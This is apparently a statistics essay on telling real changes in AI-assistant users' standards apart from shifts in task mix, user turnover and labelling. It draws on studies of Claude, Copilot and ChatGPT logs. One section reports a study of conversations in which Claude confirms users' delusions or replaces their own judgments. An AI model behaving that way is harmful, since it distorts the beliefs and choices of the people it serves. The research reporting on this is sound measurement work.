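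Very fine categories leave too few conversations in each cell. With a true acceptance rate of 75%, the standard error is about 1 point for a cell of 2,000 conversations and about 10 points for a cell of 20. An empty cell has no acceptance rate, so the formula cannot be applied. Standardisation can make the noise worse by giving a rare category a large weight. If the fixed mix contains 19% coursework, coursework counts for 19% of the result even in a holiday month with few students.

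The signs of thin cells are rates that jump from month to month and results that change when the analyst merges periods. Thin cells can affect both parts of a decomposition, as they did in a study of births at a maternity centre in Kazakhstan. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* (2026) first compared 2015 with 2025 and found that the changing mix of birthweights had raised mortality by 0.45 per 1,000. Because the smallest weight bands contained few births, the study repeated the comparison with three years pooled at each end. The mix then appeared to have lowered mortality by 0.91 per 1,000, and the within-band part shrank from -8.01 to -4.65. An analyst of assistant logs can also pool months, merge sparse categories with similar ones, or leave out the sparse categories and report their share of conversations.

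The labels can also change while the tasks stay the same, for example when a company replaces the language model that assigns them or edits the model's instructions. Category shares then usually jump on the date of the change, whereas real changes in use tend to be gradual, except around holidays and product launches. The best check is to run the old and new labellers on the same conversations. If they disagree, the analyst should relabel the whole period with one of them, if the company has kept the old conversations.

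A labeller's errors can bias the decomposition even if the labeller never changes. Suppose users keep accepting 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones while the mix moves from 50/50 to 30/70. The average falls from 75% to 69%, entirely because of the mix. Now suppose the labeller mislabels a fifth of easy tasks as hard and a fifth of hard tasks as easy. Acceptance will appear to fall from 84% to 79% on tasks labelled "easy", because more of them are really hard, and from 66% to 63% on tasks labelled "hard". The decomposition then attributes only 2 of the 6 points to the mix and the other 4 to lower acceptance within each category, even though acceptance on easy and hard tasks did not change.

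In this case the error makes users look stricter, but if tasks had shifted towards easy ones, it would make them look more lenient. The analyst can estimate the error rate by checking a sample by hand in each period, and then work out how much of the within-task part the error might explain.

### A stratified trend in rated Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced these problems in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of a year of conversations with Claude. They examined *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion or writes every message in a user's romantic relationship. The researchers had to separate changes in the mix of tasks from changes within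 tasks, as a study of acceptance would, although disempowerment potential is not a measure of standards.

The researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled over 500,000 from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 from each full month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A change of labeller cannot explain the rise, because the researchers applied the same classification prompts to every month.

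Sharma and colleagues conclude that a shift in subjects cannot explain the whole trend. The six subject areas with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, all grew as a share of the sample, while software development shrank. But rates also rose within the high-risk areas.

The rate of disempowerment potential also appears to have risen within software. The researchers report a correlation of -0.92 between software's monthly share of the sample and its monthly rate. Since the share was falling, the rate must generally have been higher in the later months. This makes it less likely that the trend comes only from a changing mix among the high-risk subjects. The researchers don't calculate how much of the rise came from the mix and how much from changes within subjects, although their data would allow a Kitagawa decomposition.

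The researchers also decline to name a single cause for the rise within subjects. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, and a new model alone would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability in users, such as distress or isolation, also became more common. The researchers doubt that people's lives became so much harder in a year. Users may have grown more comfortable talking about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

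Feedback can change even if the conversations don't. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer users press thumbs down because of a simple failure, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations in a month have disempowerment potential and 300 others are complaints about failed tasks. If the complaints halve, the total falls to 850 and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 5.9%, even though there are still 50 of them. Stratifying by subject would not fully remove this effect, because complaints about failures can fall within every subject.

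The paper also reports something close to an acceptance trend, with thumbs-up ratings rising from 75.7% of all ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Under the threshold model, a fall in standards of 0.29 standard deviations would produce this rise. However, the models improved over the year, the subjects changed, and users may have changed when they bothered to rate. The paper gives no monthly thumbs-up rates by subject, so an outsider cannot standardise the trend. The decline in software's share is unlikely to explain the rise alone. If the thumbs-up rate were 20 percentage points lower in software than elsewhere, software's share would have had to fall by 40 points to raise the average by 8.

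### When changed standards alter what people ask

Adjusting for the task mix can hide a change in users' standards, because that change may itself alter the mix. Someone who used to write her own condolence letters may come to find the assistant's good enough and start asking for them. If she then accepts nearly all of them, her average acceptance rate rises because her standard has fallen. Standardising to her old mix, which contained few or no such letters, removes most of that rise.

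The objection is correct, and it applies whenever an analyst adjusts for something that lies between a cause and its effect. The adjustment is still useful because the adjusted and unadjusted figures measure different things. In the invented example, the unadjusted figure shows no change in the share of the assistant's work that people accept. The adjusted figure shows that this share would have risen by 6 points if people had kept bringing the same tasks. That is closer to a measure of standard lowering, which is defined for a fixed task. A company that wants to know how much unsatisfactory work its users receive may care more about the unadjusted figure. A published study should give both figures and the part due to the mix, so that readers who believe falling standards changed the mix can count that part as standard lowering too.

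Some shifts in tasks have clear causes unrelated to users' standards, such as school holidays or the arrival of Claude Code, so adjusting for them doesn't remove any effect of falling standards. When the cause is unclear, timing can help. If users first become more lenient about the tasks they already bring and only later bring new ones, falling standards may have caused the shift. If the new tasks come first, that explanation is weaker.

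Even after adjusting for task mix, the estimated change in users' standards can have the wrong sign. Suppose that only lenient users bring hard tasks at first, and they accept 70% of the outputs. Over the year, stricter users relax enough to try the assistant on hard tasks too, but they accept only 50% of the outputs. If both groups bring equally many hard tasks, acceptance on those tasks falls from 70% to 60%. Users seem to have become more demanding, although nobody has raised their standard and the stricter users have lowered theirs. Standardising by task cannot correct this, because the people bringing the task have changed. The analyst can detect it by looking separately at users who brought hard tasks from the start, whose acceptance rate in this example stays at 70%.

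## Comparing users with their own past

Adjusting for the task mix doesn't correct for changes in who uses the assistant. An analyst can deal with this by comparing each user with the same user at an earlier date. If one person has always been stricter than another, that difference doesn't affect the trend. Three common ways to do this are cohort curves, paired comparisons and regression with fixed effects, each of which removes more confounding than the one before.

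### From cohort curves to paired comparisons

A cohort curve shows the average acceptance rate, month by month, of everyone who signed up in the same period. New users cannot join a past cohort, so they cannot move its curve, which is why splitting users by cohort was so revealing in the Reddit study. But the curve can still move without any change in standards, because people leave and those who stay may use the assistant more or less than before.

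A paired comparison avoids both problems. For each user, the analyst subtracts the acceptance rate in an early period from the rate in a late one, and averages these differences over users. A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error to get *t*. The standard error is *s*/√*n* for *n* users whose differences have standard deviation *s*. With 400 users, an average rise of 2 points and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 1 point and *t* is 2, which is just significant at the usual 5% level.

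The average change can be near zero even when users changed in opposite directions, so the spread of the changes matters too. If users have 20 conversations in each period and a constant acceptance rate of 75%, their measured changes will have a standard deviation of about 14 points by chance alone. If the observed standard deviation is 16 points, that of the real changes is about √(16² − 14²) ≈ 8 points. With an average near zero, this means some users have become noticeably more accepting and others less.

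Paired comparisons include only people present in both periods. They do not control for changes in the tasks those people bring or in the model they use.

### The regression equation

A regression can adjust for users, tasks and model versions together. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the user accepted the output in conversation *j* and 0 otherwise. If user *i* had that conversation, about task *k*, with model version *v*, then

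*y*ⱼ = αᵢ + γₖ + δᵥ + β*T*ⱼ + εⱼ,

where *T*ⱼ is the user's tenure in months at the time. The terms αᵢ, γₖ and δᵥ are fixed effects, separate constants for each user, task and version.

| Term | What it represents | What it removes from the tenure trend |
|---|---|---|
| αᵢ | How readily user *i* accepts outputs in general | Permanent differences between people, such as strictness, occupation or native language |
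| γₖ | How often users accept outputs on task *k* | Shifts towards tasks with higher or lower acceptance |
| δᵥ | How often users accept outputs from version *v* | Changes in quality that affect all users and tasks equally |
| β*T*ⱼ | Change in acceptance with tenure | Nothing, since this is the trend to be estimated |
| εⱼ | Everything else | Nothing |

If β is 0.01, acceptance rises by 1 percentage point per month of tenure for the same user, task and version. But tenure and calendar time advance together, so β and the version effects are hard to tell apart when all users switch versions on the same day.

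A user with only one conversation contributes nothing to the estimate of β, because there is no earlier conversation to compare it with. Among other users, those with longer histories get more weight. If two users have the same number of conversations but one user's are spread over twice as long, that user gets four times the weight. The estimate therefore describes long-standing users better than people who tried the assistant for a month. The analyst should also cluster the standard errors by user, because conversations by the same person resemble each other. Otherwise 1,000 conversations by ten people will look as informative as 1,000 by 1,000 people.

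The linear equation makes β easy to interpret but fits the threshold model only roughly. A version based on the bell curve would fit better, but it requires estimating a constant for every user, which is unreliable for people with few conversations. For someone who accepts everything, no finite constant fits. Many analysts therefore start with the linear version and check whether β has the same sign in the other.

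*Worth the Wait?* used fixed effects of this kind to study whether slow chatbot answers discourage people from asking a second question. Its data came from compar:IA, a site where visitors compare models. Across all visitors, when an answer took about 2.7 times as long as usual, the follow-up rate was 1.8 percentage points lower. When each visitor was compared only with themselves, it was 1.5 points lower, so permanent differences between visitors explained little of the pattern. The within-visitor estimate used 280,993 conversations instead of 324,029, presumably because many visitors had only one.

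### A user fixed effect in two invented users

Mira and Tom both signed up in January. They use the same model for the same kind of task, but Mira is much stricter. She uses the assistant heavily in January and rarely in June, while Tom does the reverse.

| User | Month | Conversations | Acceptance rate | Tenure in months | Acceptance minus user's average | Tenure minus user's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
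| Mira | January | 100 | 60% | 0 | -0.8 | -1 |
| Mira | June | 25 | 64% | 5 | +3.2 | +4 |
| Tom | January | 25 | 88% | 0 | -3.2 | -4 |
| Tom | June | 100 | 92% | 5 | +0.8 | +1 |

Across all conversations, acceptance rose from 65.6% in January to 86.4% in June, a gain of almost 21 points. Yet each user's rate rose by only 4 points. The other 17 points or so come from Tom's growing share of the conversations.

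Including a user fixed effect is equivalent to subtracting each person's own averages, as in the last two columns. Mira accepted 60.8% of outputs over all her conversations and Tom 91.2%. Subtracting these averages removes the effect of Tom's greater leniency. All four rows then lie on a single line, with acceptance rising by 0.8 points per month of tenure. This slope is the regression's estimate of β, and over five months it adds up to the correct 4 points.

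### What a user fixed effect cannot remove

We cannot tell from the regression why Mira and Tom accept 4 points more than they used to. They may have lowered their standards or learned to write better prompts. A user fixed effect removes only traits that stay constant, and both leniency and prompting skill can grow with tenure. So can careless reading and an assistant's memory of earlier conversations, which can improve its answers for long-standing users even if the model version is the same.

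People do change how they write prompts. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated the wording of WildChat requests from their content and compared long-term users' first and twentieth requests. First requests were mostly bare instructions. By the twentieth, users more often supplied context, such as background details or a text to work on. The wording of each user's consecutive requests also became increasingly similar. This convergence was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's requests, so it reflects change over time and not just each person's fixed style. They did not determine whether the added context led to better answers.

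Much of this change seems to happen early. In a second analysis of the same log, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that users settle into their habits of expression within a handful of conversations, which Hicke and Tomlinson put at three to five. Phrases from a user's early conversations were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. An analyst can therefore leave out each user's first five conversations and estimate β again. If acceptance rises only during those first conversations, learning to prompt is a plausible cause. If it keeps rising for months after people's wording has settled, learning is a weaker explanation, though people may still get better at choosing what to include.

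The check needs repeating after a model upgrade. When WildChat users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting with their wording again, so an upgrade can change prompting and output quality at the same time. The same study found that people who varied their wording more at the start kept using the chatbot for longer, so long-standing users may have been unusual from the beginning.

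Controlling for prompt length or the amount of context in the regression can remove some of the effect of better prompting. But, as with the task mix, this can also hide a fall in standards, because lower standards can themselves make prompts shorter. For example, a user who no longer cares whether a cover letter sounds like her may stop pasting in her old letters.

### Linking conversations to people

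All of these comparisons depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. Logins show this more reliably than hashed network addresses, although families and colleagues sometimes share an account.

Merging two people into one is especially harmful. If Mira and Tom shared a network address and the log identified users by address, they would appear as one person whose acceptance rose by almost 21 points. A user fixed effect would not help, because the log would contain only one "user".

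Splitting one person into two does less damage. When someone gets a new address, their recorded tenure restarts at zero but still grows by one month every month. A steady trend can therefore still be estimated from the split records, though less precisely. Splitting distorts comparisons between new and long-standing users more, because some apparent newcomers have years of practice.

WildChat shows how short such fragments can be. After filtering, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million hashed addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. To filter out shared networks, they excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This protects against merging several people into one user, but it may also remove some individual users, since anyone who has one conversation a day will pass 161 in less than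 six months.

### What changed among Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson made the most direct comparison so far between the trend across all of an assistant's users and the trends within individual users. They studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. A simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who tried Copilot for a day or two, so the researchers grouped users by the number of days they were active, from one day up to 50 or more, and drew about 250 from each group. The 11,905 sampled users had 812,650 conversations.

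The researchers divided each person's active days into four quarters and compared the first and last quarters with paired t-tests. They did this separately for people with low activity (up to 10 days), middle activity (11 to 25) and high activity (26 or more). Individual habits were very stable. The complexity of people's messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%, and task completion rose by at most 2%. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. Differences between users of different activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within users.

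The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half across the population but fell for individual users with mid-level activity.

New users explain the discrepancy. The researchers grouped people who were active on one to four days, who make up much of the population, by the date of their first conversation. Those who joined later wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks, in line with the population trend. Practice doesn't explain the gap between activity levels either, since the most active users differed from the others from the start. Anyone looking only at the population trend would have concluded that Copilot's users were learning quickly.

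Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, which also concerns Copilot in Bing, reports that novices' tasks are gradually becoming more complex. This needn't contradict the finding that individuals barely change, because the people who count as novices differ from month to month, and those who join the group later may have more complex tasks.

Copilot users also used the assistant for fewer purposes and subjects over time, with the number of each falling by roughly 10 to 30% between the first and last quarters of their histories. If people drop the tasks that went badly, their overall acceptance rate will rise even if their standards stay the same. The task fixed effect removes this bias if the task categories are narrow enough.

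When the researchers repeated the analysis on WildChat, they again found that individuals changed less than the population. But WildChat's low- and middle-activity users broadened their range of tasks, and the gaps between activity levels were much smaller. These differences may be partly because hashed addresses don't identify individual users reliably. WildChat's users, even those who used the chatbot on only a few days, also had purposes and subjects most like those of Copilot's most active users. Findings about prompting habits in WildChat may therefore not apply to casual users of a mainstream assistant.

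The measure of completion is the weakest part of the study. Human annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.25), often because one counted a conversation that began and ended with "Hi" as complete and the other didn't. Random labelling errors make real changes look smaller. If the labeller mislabels a fifth of complete conversations and a fifth of incomplete ones, a true rise of 10 percentage points will appear as 6. But the same errors would shrink the population trend and the gaps between activity levels in the same proportion, so they cannot explain why the changes within users were so much smaller. If active users tend to make more concrete requests, that could explain part of the gap between activity levels.

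The trajectory plots leave out everyone active on fewer than four days, because their histories cannot be divided into quarters. Many Copilot users fall into this group, including people who tried the assistant, disliked it and left. The time between first and last quarter also varies greatly, from a few days for someone active on four days in one week to months for others. The plots stop at each person's fiftieth active day, so they would not show a change that took a year of daily use to develop.

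The data are also from 2024, when around half or more of Copilot tasks were simple factual look-ups. People who now leave an assistant to work alone for hours can reduce their checking by more than those users could, and they risk greater losses if they do.

The study doesn't establish that users' standards stay the same, because a language model judged whether tasks were complete, and users could have become more lenient without affecting the result. The study does give a strong reason to distrust population trends. If acceptance behaved like the other measures, a rise of 6 points in the population would correspond to a rise of about 2 points in the typical user. A rise in acceptance within users while independently judged completion stayed flat would be better evidence that users had become more lenient, because better prompts should raise both.

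### The tenure gap on Claude.ai

A company can also compare users of different tenure at a single point in time. Anthropic did this with conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. It counted users as high-tenure if they had signed up at least six months earlier, then regressed conversation success, as judged by Claude, on whether the user was high-tenure.

| What the regression adjusts for | Higher success among high-tenure users |
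|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 percentage points |
| Task | About 3 points |
| Task, model, use case and country | About 4 points |

The task adjustment uses fixed effects for O*NET tasks and for clusters of similar requests, such as financial analysis of particular companies. The gap shrinks because high-tenure users bring more of the tasks that tend to succeed. It widens again with the full set of controls, which suggests that high-tenure users doing the same task were more often in situations where success was less likely.

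Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but also names two other explanations. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, or people who got poor results may have left. The table below gives an invented example of each, assuming the model stays the same. In the departures example, half of each cohort succeed in 80% of conversations and the other half in 60%, and two thirds of the less successful half leave within six months.

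| Explanation | New users, February | High-tenure users, February | Same high-tenure users when new | Their whole cohort when new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 70% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| More skilled early adopters | 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Departure of less successful users | 70% | 75% | 75% | 70% |

A sample from February contains only the first two columns of figures, which are the same in every row. The third column shows whether individuals improved. The fourth shows whether the people who stayed were already better than the rest of their cohort. Calculating it requires records of the people who left, which Anthropic acknowledges its sample doesn't include.

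Adding user fixed effects to one week of data would not solve the problem. Nearly everyone stays in the same tenure group all week, so the fixed effects would absorb the tenure variable. Only people who passed the six-month mark that week would contribute to the estimate, and nobody learns much in a few days. The analyst needs to observe the same people over many months.

If the regression used users' own verdicts instead of Claude's assessment, falling user standards could also explain the gap. They would produce the same figures as learning in every column, so even a long panel of acceptance rates could not by itself distinguish the two explanations.

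### Growth within ChatGPT cohorts

Research on ChatGPT seems at first to contradict the finding that users hardly change. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages occurred within sign-up cohorts, so the arrival of new users with more personal interests cannot account for most of it. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of their paper, adds that the share of work messages fell in every age group.

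But a cohort's mix of messages can change even if no user's own mix does. The share of personal messages will rise if people who use ChatGPT mostly for work leave, or if people who use it mostly for personal tasks start sending more messages. The second possibility is realistic, since OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that cohorts become more active over time, which it attributes to better models and to people discovering new uses. The personal share will rise if this growth is concentrated among people who already use ChatGPT mostly for personal tasks.

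People may also have moved their work elsewhere. The study covers only consumer accounts. Someone whose employer buys a business subscription may start sending work messages through the business account and keep asking personal questions through her old one. Her consumer account would then show a strong shift towards personal use, even though she asks ChatGPT for the same things as before.

Several differences between the studies could also explain why ChatGPT's cohorts changed more than Copilot's users, even if many ChatGPT users really did change. The Copilot data cover six months. The ChatGPT data cover more than a year, during which ChatGPT gained features, such as better image generation, that gave people new things to do. The studies also used different measures. The Copilot study would count looking up a tax rule as an information look-up whether it was for a client or for oneself,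 but only the first is work. The ChatGPT study measured shares of all messages, which gives extra weight to the people who send the most, whereas the Copilot study averaged over users. OpenAI could find out how much individuals changed by comparing each user's earlier and later shares of personal messages.

The ChatGPT study also tracks satisfaction over time, using a classifier that labelled each interaction as good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. According to Solveo, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Excluding unknown cases, the good share therefore rose from about 75% to just over 80%. Under the threshold model, either a fall in users' standards of about 0.17 standard deviations or a modest improvement in the AI models would be enough to produce this rise.

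Changes in the broad subjects of conversation probably explain little of the rise. Technical help, where good interactions outnumber bad ones by only 2.7 to 1 (a good share of 73%), fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5%. Moving those 7% of messages to subjects with a good share of around 80% adds about half a percentage point to the overall share. Growth in requests involving images and other media had the opposite effect, because these have the lowest ratio, at 1.7 to 1. Shifts towards easier requests within each subject could still matter.

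The published ratio isn't adjusted for who was using ChatGPT or which model they had. Like thumbs-up ratings, it also depends on who responds. If a quarter of the people who would have complained closed the window instead, the ratio would rise from 3 to 4 with no change in satisfaction or standards.

The labels are also uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and human annotators barely agreed on interaction quality, with a kappa of 0.13. The study also excluded deactivated accounts. If it did so when the data were extracted, people active in late 2024 had more time to deactivate their accounts and drop out of the data than people active in July 2025. The earlier figures would then be missing more of the dissatisfied users, and the true rise in satisfaction could be larger than published.

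## Correcting for users who leave

OpenAI's ChatGPT study excluded deactivated accounts, but many people who lose interest in an assistant stop using it without deactivating their accounts. The analyst therefore has to decide how long a silence counts as leaving. If the cut-off is 60 days without a conversation, someone who returns after a three-month break will wrongly count as a departure. A longer cut-off would avoid this error. But if the data end on 31 December, even the 60-day cut-off cannot identify anyone who stopped after 1 November, so there will appear to be no departures in the last two months. The analyst can choose a cut-off by checking how many users return after silences of different lengths, and should ignore departure rates for the final stretch of data.

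People who move to another product or open a second account seem to have left too. Records can also go missing while the user stays, a problem that EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* notes in administrative data.

Where possible, the analyst should separate departures by reason, because some have little to do with satisfaction. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began interviewing American families annually in 1968, had lost 51% of its original members by 1989. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) estimates that the loss was 44% among those still alive.

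### Random and selective departure

Attrition biases a trend only if it is related to the outcome. Departure is *random* if it is unrelated to how users judge outputs. Random departure makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, even if a panel loses half its members.

Whether users leave may instead depend on something in the log, such as a low acceptance rate in the previous month. Fitzgerald and colleagues call this *selection on observables*. In this case, among users with the same recorded history, those who leave would have accepted as much as those who stay. Statisticians often call such data "missing at random", a confusing name because dissatisfied users may be far more likely to leave.

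*Selection on unobservables* means that users with identical records leave at different rates, for reasons related to the verdicts they would have given later. For example, someone might accept a summary of a contract, discover a week later that it left out a penalty clause, and stop using the assistant. The log shows only that the user accepted the summary.

### One pattern of departures, two opposite errors

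In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 500 accept 90% of outputs in January and 500 accept 60%, so the average acceptance rate is 75%. The users' standards, the model and the tasks stay the same, but 10% of the first group and 60% of the second leave before February. The remaining 450 and 200 users had an average acceptance rate in January of (450 × 90 + 200 × 60)/650 = 80.8%.

If the difference between users is permanent, the remaining 650 people again accept 80.8% in February. The average over everyone present has risen from 75% to 80.8%, although no individual has changed.

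Now suppose that the users are all alike, and that those with the low rate had a bad month. Each user is equally likely to have a good or bad month, regardless of the month before. In February about half of the remaining users have a good month and half a bad one, so they accept 75% on average. The average over everyone present stays at 75%, but the remaining users seem to have become stricter because their rate has fallen from 80.8% to 75%. This is *regression to the mean*. Users who stayed because they had a good January tend to have a more ordinary February.

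| | Permanent difference | Good or bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, January | 75% | 75% |
| Remaining users, January | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Remaining users, February | 80.8% | 75% |
| Change in the average over everyone present | +5.8 points | 0 |
| Change within the remaining users | 0 | -5.8 points |

User fixed effects therefore give the right answer in the permanent case but create an error in the temporary one, which could hide a real fall in standards. Verbeek and Nijman (1992) prove more generally, in *Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models*, that fixed effects remain valid if departure depends on a user's permanent traits, but generally not if it depends on temporary shocks that also affect the outcome. In one of their simulations of such shocks, the fixed-effects estimate from a balanced panel was 90% below the true value.

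Real users probably fall between these two cases. If half of the January gap persists, the average over everyone present rises by 2.9 points and the rate within the remaining users falls by 2.9, even though there was no real change.

### Weighting the users who remain

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to remaining users who were less likely to stay. Users with a 90% acceptance rate in January had a 0.9 chance of staying, so each gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. Those with a 60% rate had a 0.4 chance, so each gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 450 remaining users in the first group then count as 500, as do the 200 in the second.

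The analyst applies the same weights to both months. January's weighted average is 75% in either case, as it was for the full group. If the differences between users are permanent, February's weighted average is (500 × 90 + 500 × 60)/1,000 = 75%. If they were due to chance, both sets of users average 75% in February, so the weighted average is again 75%. The estimated change is zero in both cases, and the analyst doesn't need to know which one applies.

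With real data, the analyst has to estimate each user's chance of staying. Usually, this means fitting a regression on everyone present in January to predict who will still be there in February, based on their acceptance rate, number of conversations, kinds of task and tenure. Over a longer period, the monthly chances multiply. Someone with a 90% chance of staying each month has a 53% chance of lasting six months and gets a weight of 1.9, while someone with a monthly chance of 70% gets a weight of 8.5. Departures prompted by a model upgrade need a separate estimate, because the new version may drive away different people.

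Adding January's acceptance rate as a control in the regression for February does not make the same correction. As Fitzgerald and colleagues point out, this changes the question to how acceptance varies among people with the same past acceptance. The analyst wants the trend for the whole original group, which includes people with very different past acceptance rates.

Weighting fails if users with the same history leave for reasons that the log doesn't contain. Suppose all 1,000 users accept 75% of outputs in January. Half of them then discover serious mistakes in work they had accepted and would accept only 60% in February, while the other half would accept 90%. If 60% of the disappointed users leave and 10% of the others do, the remaining users accept 80.8%. Everyone had the same record, so everyone gets the same weight, and the weighted average is also 80.8%. If nobody had left, the average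 would have been 75%.

Weighting also fails if nobody with a certain history stays, because there is nobody to count more heavily. If only 1% stay, each gets a weight of 100, so five people represent 500. Analysts often cap such weights, which makes the result less noisy but brings back some of the bias.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any account of why people left can still calculate the range of possible averages. In the permanent case, the remaining 65% of users accept 80.8% of outputs in February, which contributes 0.65 × 80.8 = 52.5 points to the original group's average. The missing 35% could have accepted anywhere from none to all of their outputs, which would add between 0 and 35 points, so the average lies between 52.5% and 87.5%.

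This range includes the true value of 75%, but it also allows for a fall of 22.5 points or a rise of 12.5. Collecting more users doesn't narrow the range, because its width always equals the share of users who left. Assumptions about those users can narrow it. If the analyst is confident that they would have accepted between 50% and 80% of outputs, the range shrinks to between 70% and 80.5%. Readers can judge whether the 50% and 80% limits are reasonable more easily than they can judge a weighting model.

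### Testing whether future leavers already differ

A simple check is to compare the January acceptance rates of people who later left with those of people who stayed. In the example, the rates were 64.3% for those who left and 80.8% for those who stayed. Fitzgerald and colleagues run this test in two ways, regressing departure on the initial outcome and regressing the initial outcome on later departure. Both test the same thing, but the second directly shows the size of the difference.

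The analyst cannot tell from the January gap alone whether the difference is permanent, but earlier months can help. If future leavers also accepted fewer outputs in November and December, they were probably stricter or worse served all along. If their rate dropped only in January, they probably had a bad month. Fitzgerald and colleagues separate these effects by using both a person's past average and recent deviations from it to predict whether that person will leave.

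In their income survey, people who later left already differed considerably from those who stayed. Among male heads of household aged 25 to 64, those who later left had earned about 20% less in 1968, and 53% had less than 12 years of schooling, compared with 32% of those who stayed. But the recorded characteristics explained very little of the attrition, and some of the differences faded. The researchers compared the panel with a large government survey that draws fresh samples and found that the panel had remained roughly representative despite losing half its members.

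An analyst of assistant logs shouldn't count on the same outcome. People stop answering surveys for many reasons unrelated to their income, but bad answers are an obvious reason to stop using an assistant. Finding no early difference between users who leave and users who stay doesn't rule out bias either, since a user with an ordinary January may leave because of something that happened in February.

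Verbeek and Nijman propose comparing the trend in a balanced panel with the trend in the full, unbalanced one. If departures don't bias the trend, the two should differ only by chance. In the example they differ by 5.8 points whether the January gap was permanent or temporary, so the test would detect a problem but not show which trend to believe. If both estimates use user fixed effects, the test also needs more than two months of data, because people who appear only in January don't affect either estimate.

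Even with three periods, the fixed-effects version of this test is weak. Verbeek and Nijman simulated panels of 500 people in which shocks to the outcome also affected whether people responded. The test would detect the problem only about 22% of the time, compared with 77% for a *random-effects* version, which also uses differences between people.

They also added the number of periods in which each person appears to a random-effects regression. If that number helps to predict the outcome, long-lasting users differ from the rest. This test worked well when response depended on a permanent characteristic, but had almost no power when it depended on changing circumstances. Fixed effects already deal with permanent characteristics, so an analyst who uses them mainly needs to detect the effect of changing circumstances, which this test rarely does.

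### Modelling the decision to leave

A *selection model* tries to correct for unrecorded reasons by estimating one equation for the outcome and another for staying. The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman. It assumes that the unrecorded influences on the two are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. For a group in which a share *s* of users stay, the average among the remaining users is then

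observed average = μ + η × *g*(*s*), with *g*(*s*) = φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*))/*s*,

where μ is the average that the whole group would have had and η measures how strongly staying is related to acceptance. Φ⁻¹(*s*) is the point on the bell curve with a share *s* below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point.

One observed average isn't enough to estimate both μ and η. The analyst also needs an *exclusion restriction*, a variable that affects whether people stay but not what they accept. Most user characteristics don't qualify, because traits such as occupation or experience may affect both. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest looking for influences outside a person's control, such as interview payments, but found none in their survey that varied independently of the people interviewed.

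DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006), in *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition*, recommend creating such a variable by randomly choosing which participants to pursue harder. An assistant company could send reminders to a random half of its users. Suppose 50% of users stay without reminders and accept 81.4% of outputs, while 80% stay with reminders and accept 77.8%. The values of *g* are 0.80 and 0.35, so η is 3.6/0.45 = 8 points, and μ is 77.8 − 8 × 0.35 = 75%. The reminders kept users who accept less, and the resulting drop in the acceptance rate shows roughly how much less the users who still left would accept.

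This works only if the reminder has no other effect on acceptance. An email that gave prompting tips or encouraged people to try easier tasks would violate this assumption. The calculation also depends on assuming a normal distribution, because a fifth of users are missing even with reminders and the formula has to extrapolate to them.

DiNardo and colleagues tried the approach on Moving to Opportunity, a US housing voucher experiment in which the survey team had in effect chosen 30% of participants at random for intensive follow-up. For some outcomes, official records covered nearly everyone, so the researchers could check the corrections against them. The bias from missing answers was small, but only about 10% of participants were missing.

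A *joint model* extends the idea to panels by estimating acceptance and departure together over many months. In the version that Verbeek and Nijman describe, each user has a permanent tendency to accept and a permanent tendency to stay, and monthly shocks affect both acceptance and staying. The model separately estimates the correlation between the permanent tendencies and the correlation between the shocks. If the shocks are correlated, fixed-effects estimates may be biased. The analyst must assume the form of the departure equation and the distribution of the shocks, and Verbeek and Nijman caution that the estimates depend heavily on such assumptions. A joint model is most useful for checking whether a trend holds under several plausible explanations of why people left.

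### Bounds for randomised comparisons

If a company assigns users to two groups at random, the analyst can often get much narrower bounds. Lee (2008) developed the method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and training can affect who has a job, so employed people in the two groups may not be comparable.

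Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a feature that remembers earlier conversations. After six months, 50% of them are still active, compared with 40% of the users without it. One fifth of the remaining users with the feature would have left without it, since (50 − 40)/50 = 20%. The analyst can't tell which users these are, but removing them couldn't change the average acceptance rate more than removing the fifth with the highest or lowest rates would.

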